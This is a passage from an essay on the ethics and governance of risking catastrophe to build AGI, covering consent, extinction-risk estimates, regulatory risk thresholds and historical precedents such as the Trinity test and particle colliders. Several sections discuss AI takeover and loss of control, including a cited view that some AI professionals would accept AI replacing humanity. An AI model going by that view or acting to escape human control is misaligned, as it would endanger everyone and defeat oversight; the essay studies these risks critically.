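Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. This is an appeal to hypothetical consent, which is what people would agree to if someone asked them and they understood the choice. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious accident victim. Nearly anyone would want the operation, and the doctors can't wait for an answer.

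Most of the people exposed to AGI are conscious and could be asked about the risk, but it is far from clear what they would say. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström guesses that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life, and would think the question was crazy.

Correctly guessing that people would agree to a risk isn't the same as having their permission. Someone who knows you would sell your car for £10,000 still can't leave the money on your doorstep and take the car. The guess still matters somewhat morally, because a person who would have agreed to a risk has less to complain about than one who would have refused.

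When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a commenter objected that his surgery analogy left out the patient's preferences. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that his analysis could inform it. By the same analogy, humanity has to make the decision about AGI, but humanity consists of billions of patients with different conditions who would all undergo the same operation.

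In a rich country, an 80-year-old has about a 5% chance of dying within a year, and a ten-year-old about one in 10,000. If AGI would end death and each thought only of their own survival, the 80-year-old would accept a year's delay only if it cut the risk of extinction by about five percentage points. A hundredth of a point would be enough for the child, so the two could want launch dates decades apart even if they agreed about every fact.

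In Jones's model, the poor also have more reason to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Bostrom agrees that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want AGI sooner, and says that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best date for AGI earlier. He rejects the opposing view, that someone who has lived to 70 has had a full life and the young should come first, because people might value their later years far more if they were healthy. That view would justify a much longer wait.

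People also care about one another. A grandmother might give up her chance of a cure to protect her grandchildren, though Bostrom notes that they might accept more risk to save her. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. A developer who considers only his own life expectancy is therefore likely to launch too early for everyone else.

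### Who would get the medicine

The poor have the most to gain from AGI only if they receive its benefits. Bostrom accepts that people in the leading country might gain more than others, but largely leaves the question of who benefits out of his paper. The history of HIV treatment gives some reason to worry. Effective drug combinations arrived in 1996, but in 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them, a tiny share of those who needed them.

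If AGI ended death for only a third of the world, the break-even point would fall from 0.75 to about 0.25 points. For someone the medicine never reached, any reduction in risk would be worth the wait, so a worker in Malawi could reasonably refuse a gamble that a wealthy patient in California would accept.

Defenders can reply that superintelligence might make medicine extremely cheap, and that even late treatment is better than none. Both points are fair, and African patients did eventually get the HIV drugs. But before taking the risk, the developers who rely on this argument could make a commitment, enforceable by governments, to share the benefits.

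The benefits may also not come at all. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about AGI concern a future so distant that nobody can check them now, and that investors use them to present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty. AI has improved so much since then that doubts about whether anyone can build AGI are much weaker. But the claim that AGI would end ageing is still only a prediction, and the people making it often profit when others believe it.

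### Killing and failing to save

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. A surgeon may not risk a healthy visitor's life to get a cure for a dying patient, even if the patient's chance of survival would rise by more than the visitor's would fall. If that is right, a developer who launches AGI and kills everyone does something worse than one who holds off and lets people die of cancer, and comparing the number of deaths on each side leaves out this difference.

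Decker would reply that inaction is a kind of action. That seems too simple, because nearly everyone who buys a holiday instead of donating the money to a hospital lets somebody die, and we don't treat them as killers. But the reply works better against a ban than against a company that chooses not to build AGI. A government that forbids AGI stops other people from attempting a rescue, which is more like holding back a man who is about to throw a lifebelt. He would have a strong complaint if the lifebelt were safe, but there would be good reason to restrain him if it might explode and kill everyone on the beach.

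Opponents of rushing also say that humanity can reverse a delay but not extinction. Delay is just as final for the people who die during it, but the survivors can still decide to build AGI next year, when they will know more. Bostrom worries that a short pause could become permanent, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group may prefer to wait a little longer. A pause with a fixed end date, or one that ends when developers meet a stated safety standard, would reduce this danger.

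### Safer routes to the same cures

The lives lost by delaying AGI are only those that AGI would save and nothing else would. If narrower AI tools for biology, which don't act on their own or do every kind of intellectual work, could prevent half of the deaths that AGI would prevent in the same period, the number of lives lost to delay would fall by half.

In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that medicine will reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years, without AGI. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI and be less likely to die during that time than they would be during a ten-year wait today. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is several decades away, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. This is a large gap in the argument, because the breakthrough could change the best delay from months to decades.

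Nearly five million children under five die each year, mostly from causes that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. Anyone who cites the daily death toll as a reason to build AGI quickly has an equally good reason to fund vaccines and clean water, which carry no risk of human extinction.

### The charge against utilitarians

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that many people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise wellbeing across all beings that can feel. If AIs could feel far more pleasure than humans, this view might require giving them nearly everything, or even letting them replace us. The essay cites a guess by the AI researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. It concedes that perhaps none of the utilitarians it names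 want extinction, but raises the concern that some would risk it for a happier universe.

Utilitarians have a good answer to part of this. Because they count future people, they are often more worried about extinction than anyone else. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. Nobody knows whether AIs feel anything, and if they don't, replacing humanity with them would be about the worst thing a utilitarian could do. The essay's proposal that the government block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" is also troubling, because it could mean vetting employees for their moral philosophy.

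Bostrom's case for hurrying leaves out future people and future AIs, so it isn't a total utilitarian one either. He has said that he wouldn't endorse its narrow perspective all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view. The essay also objects that a small group shouldn't gamble with everyone's future, and that objection applies whichever moral theory the developers hold.

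## How likely the catastrophe is, and how much risk is too much

Building AGI is harder to justify the more likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and people who study AI disagree enormously about the odds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so two researchers who both put the chance of extinction at 5% may reach opposite conclusions about building AGI.

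### What people in the field expect

In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He wrote this after a colleague resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has given higher figures. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that he saw a "meaningful risk" that September of an irreversible loss of control very soon. In a November lecture he said that building AI as fast as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that he also put the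 chance that within a year AI would have killed or enslaved people or otherwise wrecked normal life at "maybe 20 percent".

These figures are hard to compare because they describe different events. Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, from 2023, was the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Such a catastrophe could leave most people alive. Christiano's even odds assume the fastest possible development, so he might give a much lower figure if developers slowed down. Such details are easily lost. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) criticises p(doom), the industry's nickname for the probability that AI causes human extinction, as a figure with no data behind it, but changes the Anthropic researcher's "within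 the next decade" to "by 2030".

Other estimates come from larger groups. In the best-known survey, from 2023, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a slightly different version. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, tried to persuade one another before giving their final answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and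 can then revise their answers.

| Who answered | Outcome | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.4% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Mean 50.5% |
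| 272 experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10% |

At least half of the AI researchers gave 5% or less, but a minority gave much higher estimates, which raised the mean. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from zero to 70%. The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about AI and extinction, so they were probably already more worried than most people. The Delphi figure doesn't measure the risk of extinction, since a single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion.

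The language models' estimates vary far less than the humans' do, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. This narrower range adds little evidence. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

### Why none of these is a measurement

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but there are no past cases from which to estimate the chance that superintelligence will kill its makers. Saeri and colleagues accept that their figures summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch say the same about polls on AGI.

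In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor considered three ways to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. A forecaster can count similar past events, calculate the probability from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, or rely on judgement. Extinction by AI has no similar past events and no such theory, which leaves only judgement. Weather forecasters can test their judgement by checking whether it rained on about 70% of the days when they gave a 70% chance of rain, but nobody could keep such a record for extinction.

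This is a good reason not to care much about the difference between 5% and 10%, but it doesn't justify assuming that the risk is low. Anyone who thinks all the estimates are worthless can't also claim to know that the danger is negligible.

### The Faust parameter

In February 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, asked what chance of existential catastrophe a person would accept in return for everyone being able to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. In *Should GPT exist?*, he called the highest acceptable probability that person's "Faust parameter" and wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest probability of extinction at which someone would still let AI development continue.

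Some readers mistook the 2% for a forecast. Aaronson corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, then gave a forecast that happened to be the same, a chance of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it had a similar or higher chance of playing a central part in saving humanity. Even before AI, he had put the risk of existential catastrophe this century well above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. On those figures, AI might not raise the total risk, and he favoured going ahead with "extreme caution".

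A person's Faust parameter depends on what they would get in return. Someone who wouldn't risk extinction to learn what came before the Big Bang might risk it to end cancer. The parameter also describes only how much risk that person would accept. Unlike the Faust of legend, who staked his own soul, a developer who acts on a Faust parameter of 2% stakes everyone else's life too.

The idea is still useful because it has people set a limit before they see the estimate. A developer who says the risk is 10% but never says how much would be too much can keep accepting each new estimate.

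### Small risks and repeated ones

Häggström considers a limit far below Aaronson's, a one-in-a-million chance that a new model kills everyone:

8,000,000,000 people × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

The 8,000 deaths are an average. If developers repeated the release a million times, about one release would kill everybody and the rest would kill nobody. Häggström calls 8,000 "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. By the same calculation, even LeCun's ceiling of 0.01% would allow up to 800,000 expected deaths.

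Häggström distrusts calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, so he doesn't conclude that taking a one-in-a-million risk is always wrong. Pascal used this kind of calculation to argue that even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth any earthly sacrifice. Someone who took all such calculations literally might never cross a road, because doing so has a minuscule chance of setting off a chain of events that leads to a world war. Häggström would ignore a probability of 10⁻³⁰, but one in a million is far larger, and safety regulators routinely deal with risks of that size.

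A limit on the risk of each release must also allow for the number of releases. If every release carries the same independent risk, the total risk grows in the same way as the chance that somebody goes ahead in the unilateralist's curse. At 2% per release, the total risk is 18% after 10 releases and passes one half after 35. That many releases could come quickly. Half of the 241 models that Kauk questioned had come out in the previous eight months, though most were presumably too weak to endanger humanity. To keep the total risk below 2% over 35 releases, each release would need a risk of less than about one in 1,700.

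The risks may not be independent, however. Suppose the only danger is a 2% chance that today's training methods have a fatal flaw that would appear in any sufficiently capable model. The total risk would then stay at 2% no matter how many models companies released. But the risk from each release may rise as models become more capable, so a long run of safe releases is weak evidence that a much more capable model will be safe.

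### What regulators accept elsewhere

Regulators have used numerical benchmarks for other dangerous technologies for decades. Some are targets or guidelines rather than strict legal limits.

| Technology | Event | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear reactor | Damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| US nuclear reactor | Large early release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Dam run by the US Bureau of Reclamation | Failure of the dam | 1 in 10,000 per year |
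| British industrial site | Accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| Large passenger aircraft | Any one kind of system failure that would cause a catastrophic crash | 1 in a billion per flying hour |
| AI, if the risk is 10% per decade | Human extinction | No benchmark; the risk is about 1 in 95 per year |

A 10% risk of extinction per decade is about 100 times the benchmark for reactor core damage, which may not kill anyone.

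The aviation figure also shows how regulators can deal with risks that add up. When they set it, serious accidents happened about once in every million flying hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That gave an allowance of one such accident in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that about 100 kinds of system failure could bring down an aircraft, and divided the allowance between them to get one in a billion flying hours for each. They could divide an allowance for AI between companies or models in the same way, but no one has set one.

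That allowance is hard to set. The Bureau of Reclamation sees increasing reason to make a dam safer once the expected deaths exceed 0.001 a year. For eight billion people, the same threshold would limit the annual probability of extinction to one in eight trillion. This is far below the natural risk from asteroids, and nobody could show that any technology met it.

Very strict limits can also do harm. Aaronson blames anti-nuclear campaigners for tying up nuclear power in bureaucracy and so making the world burn more fossil fuel. People could also die if a strict limit on AI delayed cures, as the break-even calculation for delay shows.

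Several proposals would set risk thresholds for AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to say at what point severe risks from their models would be "intolerable". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk. The physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the probability that a superintelligence would escape human control before they build one.

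Nuclear engineers can calculate such probabilities partly because they know how often pumps and valves fail, but AI developers have no comparable data. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who study AI governance, therefore recommended in 2024 that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous. A company might first decide how much risk of a man-made pandemic is acceptable, then work out how much help with biology a model could give before the risk exceeded that level. This is more practical, though it depends on tests that may miss what a model can do, and the company still chooses how much danger other people should face.

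### The sceptics

Some critics think the argument for catastrophe skips too many steps. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls much of the theory of existential risk deterministic because it predicts the end of human life from the nature of superintelligence alone. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that almost none discussed the chips, money and politics that AI depends on. They also think numerical estimates make speculation seem objective. Their search ended in September 2024, so it misses two years of rapid progress, but the gap they describe is a weakness in the argument for catastrophe.

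In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan accept much more about what AI can do. They call it transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They argue that how fast its effects arrive will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. If so, people may have time to notice dangers and respond. This is more reassuring about AI that hospitals and companies choose to adopt than about AI that escapes its developers' control, which could have effects without anyone adopting it.

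Other critics think talk of extinction does harm even if the danger is real. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts people from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from people who already suffer injustice because of AI, though they still want extinction taken seriously alongside other harms.

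Lazar rejects this complaint, despite his doubts about determinism. He says that only evidence can settle whether one concern crowds out another, and that future risks might be morally more serious than present ones. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint in experiments published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments didn't measure how legislators spend their time or how foundations spend their money, which may matter more.

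Müller and Spielkamp also object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by countless future generations, because no present injustice could then ever matter as much. That is a fair objection to arguments that rely on future people, but Häggström's figure of 8,000 expected deaths counts only people alive today.

Warnings of extinction may also strengthen the companies' claim to be necessary stewards of the technology. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared essays that Altman and Amodei published in 2024 and found that both men acknowledge the risks as part of a hopeful story in which companies like theirs are indispensable. Müller and Spielkamp add that extinction is a convenient worry for a company, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't.

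This is a good reason to distrust a company's estimate, but people who don't run AI companies are worried too. Bengio, for example, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that anyone who wants costly restrictions must explain why they are needed, because a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers instead. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that uncertainty alone creates a duty of caution, partly because humans have existed for only about 1/1,500 as long as horseshoe crabs, so it is not yet clear that general intelligence helps a species survive.

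These views conflict less than they seem to. People who want a ban should justify it to those whose freedom it would limit, just as people who create a danger should justify it to those they endanger. A furniture maker can sell a new chair without first proving to a regulator that it is safe, but a drug company must prove that a new drug is safe, even if nobody has shown that it is harmful. The rule is stricter for drugs because drugs have killed people before and the company knows far more about its product than anyone else does.

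No AI has caused human extinction, but there is enough evidence of the risk to treat frontier AI like a new drug, whose maker must show that it is acceptably safe before selling it. Frontier AI's makers have signed warnings about extinction, and half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 put the risk at 5% or more. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This evidence doesn't prove that AGI would be a catastrophe, and it may not justify a permanent ban, but it does justify asking developers to show that the risk is below a stated limit. They shouldn't have to show that the risk is zero, because nobody could.

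### Whether developers are bound by their own estimates

Even if the sceptics are right that AI never had a real chance of killing everyone, a developer who believed the risk was 10% and went ahead anyway may have done something wrong.

Criminal law faces a similar problem when people attempt impossible crimes. In 1986 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld Pyare Shivpuri's conviction for attempting to deal in illegal drugs. He thought the powder he was handling was an illegal drug, but it was harmless plant material. The comparison is imperfect because AI developers aren't trying to kill anybody, but the case shows that people can be to blame for what they believed they were doing, even if the danger was imaginary. A developer who, without adequate justification, accepts what it believes is a 10% chance of killing everyone shows very little respect for their lives.

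It is less clear that this developer wrongs them. If the evidence supported a 10% estimate and everyone survived, the developer still put them at risk and was lucky. If the evidence never supported that estimate, they can complain only that the developer was willing to endanger them, which is a lesser complaint than having been endangered.

A developer must also be consistent about its own risk estimate. If a company argues that AGI is so dangerous that somebody careful must build it first, it can't deny the danger when people ask what entitles it to put them at risk. If the sceptics are right that the danger is small, the company isn't gambling with everyone's lives, but it also loses its best excuse for joining the race to build AGI.

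Wilkins asks why researchers who believe such warnings don't spend "every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls". They may sincerely think they can reduce the danger more by staying. But then they should be able to say how much risk their company creates, how much it prevents, and at what level of risk they would stop. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent doesn't answer these questions, because it covers the whole world's prospects rather than the effect of Anthropic's work.

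If developers' duties depended on what they say about the risk, those who spoke honestly would face stricter duties than those who kept quiet. A company could avoid the stricter duties by never publishing an estimate, or by putting someone in charge who is as confident as LeCun that the risk is low. The duty to justify the risk should therefore depend mainly on the evidence available to every developer, and it should be no weaker for a company that says nothing about extinction than for one that warns of it.

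## How earlier decisions with worldwide risk were taken

Before AI developers, other scientists wondered whether their work might kill everyone. Physicists asked this about the atomic bomb in 1942 and about particle colliders in 1999, and biologists asked a milder version of the question about altered bacteria in 1974. Mostly, they consulted nobody outside their own field. If these scientists had consulted the public and still got their work done, AI developers would have a poor excuse for not doing the same.

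### The Trinity test

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. Fusion releases more heat, so the reaction might spread until it had burned the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely", according to an interview in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*.

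Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later wrote up the problem in detail. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release at each temperature with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. If the losses are always greater, the reaction dies out. Where they were unsure of a number, they chose a value that made a runaway reaction look more likely. The losses were still greater at every temperature, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the worst one. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan published, puts that temperature at tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any bomb they had in mind. The three concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction, but called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

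The three men finished the paper in August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, but Häggström tells this story as if the physicists had read that ending and gone ahead anyway. The people at Trinity relied on wartime calculations, which Bethe said had settled the matter. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe later played down how much doubt there had been. James Conant, one of the leaders of the bomb project, saw the flash and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

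In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have cancelled the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

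Even an invented figure is evidence of the limit Compton thought acceptable. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The war had killed more people than that on an average day, which may be why the limit seemed reasonable to him. But the risk also fell on people in neutral countries, such as Sweden.

The leaders of the Manhattan Project decided in secret to test the atomic bomb, and most members of Congress didn't know it existed. Time magazine reported physicist Hans Bethe's assurance to a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely", but the war was over by then. No one warned the families living downwind of the test site, and radioactive fallout landed on their homes and farms. The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but they still exposed people to danger without asking them.

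### The collider reviews

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, collided gold nuclei to recreate conditions just after the Big Bang. In 1999, readers of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it couldn't, but mentioned another possibility, a "strangelet", which is a speck of a hypothetical form of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself, until the Earth was a dense ball about a hundred metres across. Wilczek thought this implausible, but it attracted press attention.

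Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger from the laboratory's collider. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) explains that no outside regulator had to approve the collider, because the US Department of Energy regulates its own laboratories. It also explains that courts had several ways of refusing to hear a challenge. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner complained that all four reviewers either planned to take part in the experiments or wanted the results for their own research.

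Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that well-established physics "firmly excluded" a disaster. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon's surface for billions of years, and that if these made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would probably be gone. Under one set of assumptions, the Moon's survival meant that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was at most about 1 in 10,000, which the first version of the paper called "a comfortable margin of error".

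Kent thought no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a figure. After he told the reviewers this, they refined the calculation to get 1 in 100,000, deleted the word "comfortable", and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government for new authorisation.

These figures are upper bounds, so the true risk could be zero, and Kent accepts that it is zero if current theory is right. But the evidence from the Moon was meant to give some protection in case the theory was wrong. Kent therefore asks whether people would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound. A group of physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, had calculated a much lower bound of 1 in 50 million. With six billion people then alive, that still allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubts that any government would have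 approved a collider certain to kill 120 people. The group's leader called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

Kent derives a stricter limit from British rules on radioactive waste, under which a risk of more than one in a million per year of killing about five people is unacceptable. If killing everyone is at least as bad, per person, as killing five, the equivalent limit is

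(10⁻⁶ × 5) ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

or one in a thousand trillion. Counting future generations would make it stricter still. An obvious objection is that this ignores what people gain from physics, and Kent partly accepts it. But then the physicists should have argued that the benefits justified the risk, instead of telling people that there was no risk worth considering.

Kent's main complaint is that the laboratory's own physicists and administrators chose the standard, and did so after the machine was built. He wanted people to agree on limits well in advance, with the help of experts who had no stake in the experiment. The astronomer Martin Rees went further in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, proposing that no experiment with a conceivable doomsday outcome should go ahead until the public, or a representative group, was satisfied that the risk fell below a threshold they had collectively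 chosen. Physicists would still estimate the risk, since they know most about strangelets, but they have no special knowledge of how much danger other people should accept.

Rees told the physicist Sean Carroll that he doesn't worry about colliders at all, and that a tiny chance of solving the world's energy problems might outweigh an even tinier chance of disaster. He still wanted reviewers with nothing to gain from the experiment.

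CERN didn't adopt his proposal for its Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts how the collider's safety case kept changing. New theories undermined the 1999 assurance that colliders couldn't make black holes, so a CERN group argued in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues added in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that cosmic rays had struck the Earth, the Sun and denser stars with more energy than the collider could produce, without destroying them. Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN. Changing the argument while keeping the conclusion looks suspicious, but honest physicists would do the same if the conclusion was right and they found better reasons for it.

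European governments had approved and paid for the machine, so it had more public backing than a private project would. But none consulted voters about the risk. ETC Group's *The black hole of unknowing* complained that the public had no say and asked what would happen in a referendum. Both colliders started up, and neither has done any harm.

### Recombinant DNA and the Cambridge board

In the 1970s, biologists temporarily stopped some experiments they thought might be dangerous. They had learned early in the decade to join DNA from different organisms, and Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold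 off on the kinds of experiment that most worried the group, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

About 140 people, mostly molecular biologists with a few lawyers and some journalists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the suspected danger, such as using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules for the research it funded.

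At Asilomar, scientists consulted other scientists. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

The people of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got more of a say. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky recombinant DNA experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and the city council called for a halt while a board of residents looked into the matter. None of the board's members did such research. They included a nun, a structural engineer and a man who ran a heating-oil business. For several months they questioned scientists on both sides and had them debate each other. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead on conditions stricter than the federal rules, including a city committee to oversee it. The council passed these conditions into law the next month.

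The process took about seven months. No epidemic followed, diabetics were using insulin made by altered bacteria by the early 1980s, and Cambridge became one of the world's centres of biotechnology. Of all these cases, this one gives the best evidence that ordinary people can examine a technical danger without panicking or simply deferring to experts. They also had real power, because the council could have refused permission.

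But a dangerous germ wouldn't have stopped at the city limits, and the board represented only Cambridge. We also don't know what Harvard's scientists would have done if the board had refused. They might have moved the work to another town.

### Solar geoengineering

Häggström thinks geoengineering may be the closest parallel to superhuman AI, because it could affect almost everyone on Earth. Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It might shift rainfall, and if people suddenly stopped, the warming it had masked would return quickly.

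In 2016 the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong distinguished explicit, implied and hypothetical consent to such a project. Requiring explicit consent from everyone would give each person the veto that troubled Hansson. Implied consent would require people to know about the plan and have a fair chance to object, and most of the world's population does not meet those conditions. Hypothetical consent is easy to claim only because it involves guessing what people would say.

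In the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), a solar geoengineering project, Harvard researchers planned to release at most about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon 20 kilometres up and study how it behaved. They first wanted to test the balloon without releasing anything, in a flight from northern Sweden in June 2021. The Saami Council, which represents indigenous Saami people in four countries, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop at all. The project's own advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had talked to people in Sweden. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

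The Saami Council objected to Harvard's balloon experiment because of what the research might lead to, though nobody thought the balloon itself would hurt anyone. People who object to training a harmless AI model on the way to AGI make the same kind of complaint. Supporters of the experiment could reply that a few organisations had blocked research that might one day protect people in Bangladesh from extreme heat, and that the Saami Council had no more authority to speak for Bangladeshis than Harvard did.

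The scientists who had set up a committee to oversee them never flew, but in 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets, which had no such committee, launched balloons carrying a little sulphur dioxide from Mexico without asking anybody. The Mexican government responded by announcing a ban.

### How AGI differs

| Case | Secrecy | Rivalry | Who could go ahead | Expected benefit | Ability to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
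| Trinity | Almost total | World war | One project | A decisive weapon | Easy before the test, but not after ignition |
| Colliders | Low | Mild | Two laboratories | Knowledge | Easy, unless the feared reaction began |
| Recombinant DNA | Low | Academic | Many laboratories | Knowledge and medicines | Easy, unless a dangerous germ spread |
| Solar geoengineering | Low so far | Low so far | Many countries and some companies | A cooler planet | Easy before large-scale use, dangerous after |
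| AGI | Partial | Commercial and military | A few companies and governments | Possibly enormous | Easy before training, perhaps impossible after a loss of control |

Building AGI most resembles the Trinity test in the pressure to go first, which can outlast its cause. The Allies started their bomb projects because they feared Germany would build a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and no other enemy was close to having one. But the United States was still fighting Japan and had a nearly finished weapon that it wanted to use, so it tested the bomb ten weeks after the surrender.

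Compton also had an excuse that AI companies lack. He couldn't ask the public about the bomb without revealing the project to the enemy. The public already knows that companies are trying to build AGI, and those companies could keep their technical secrets while people debated whether to build it.

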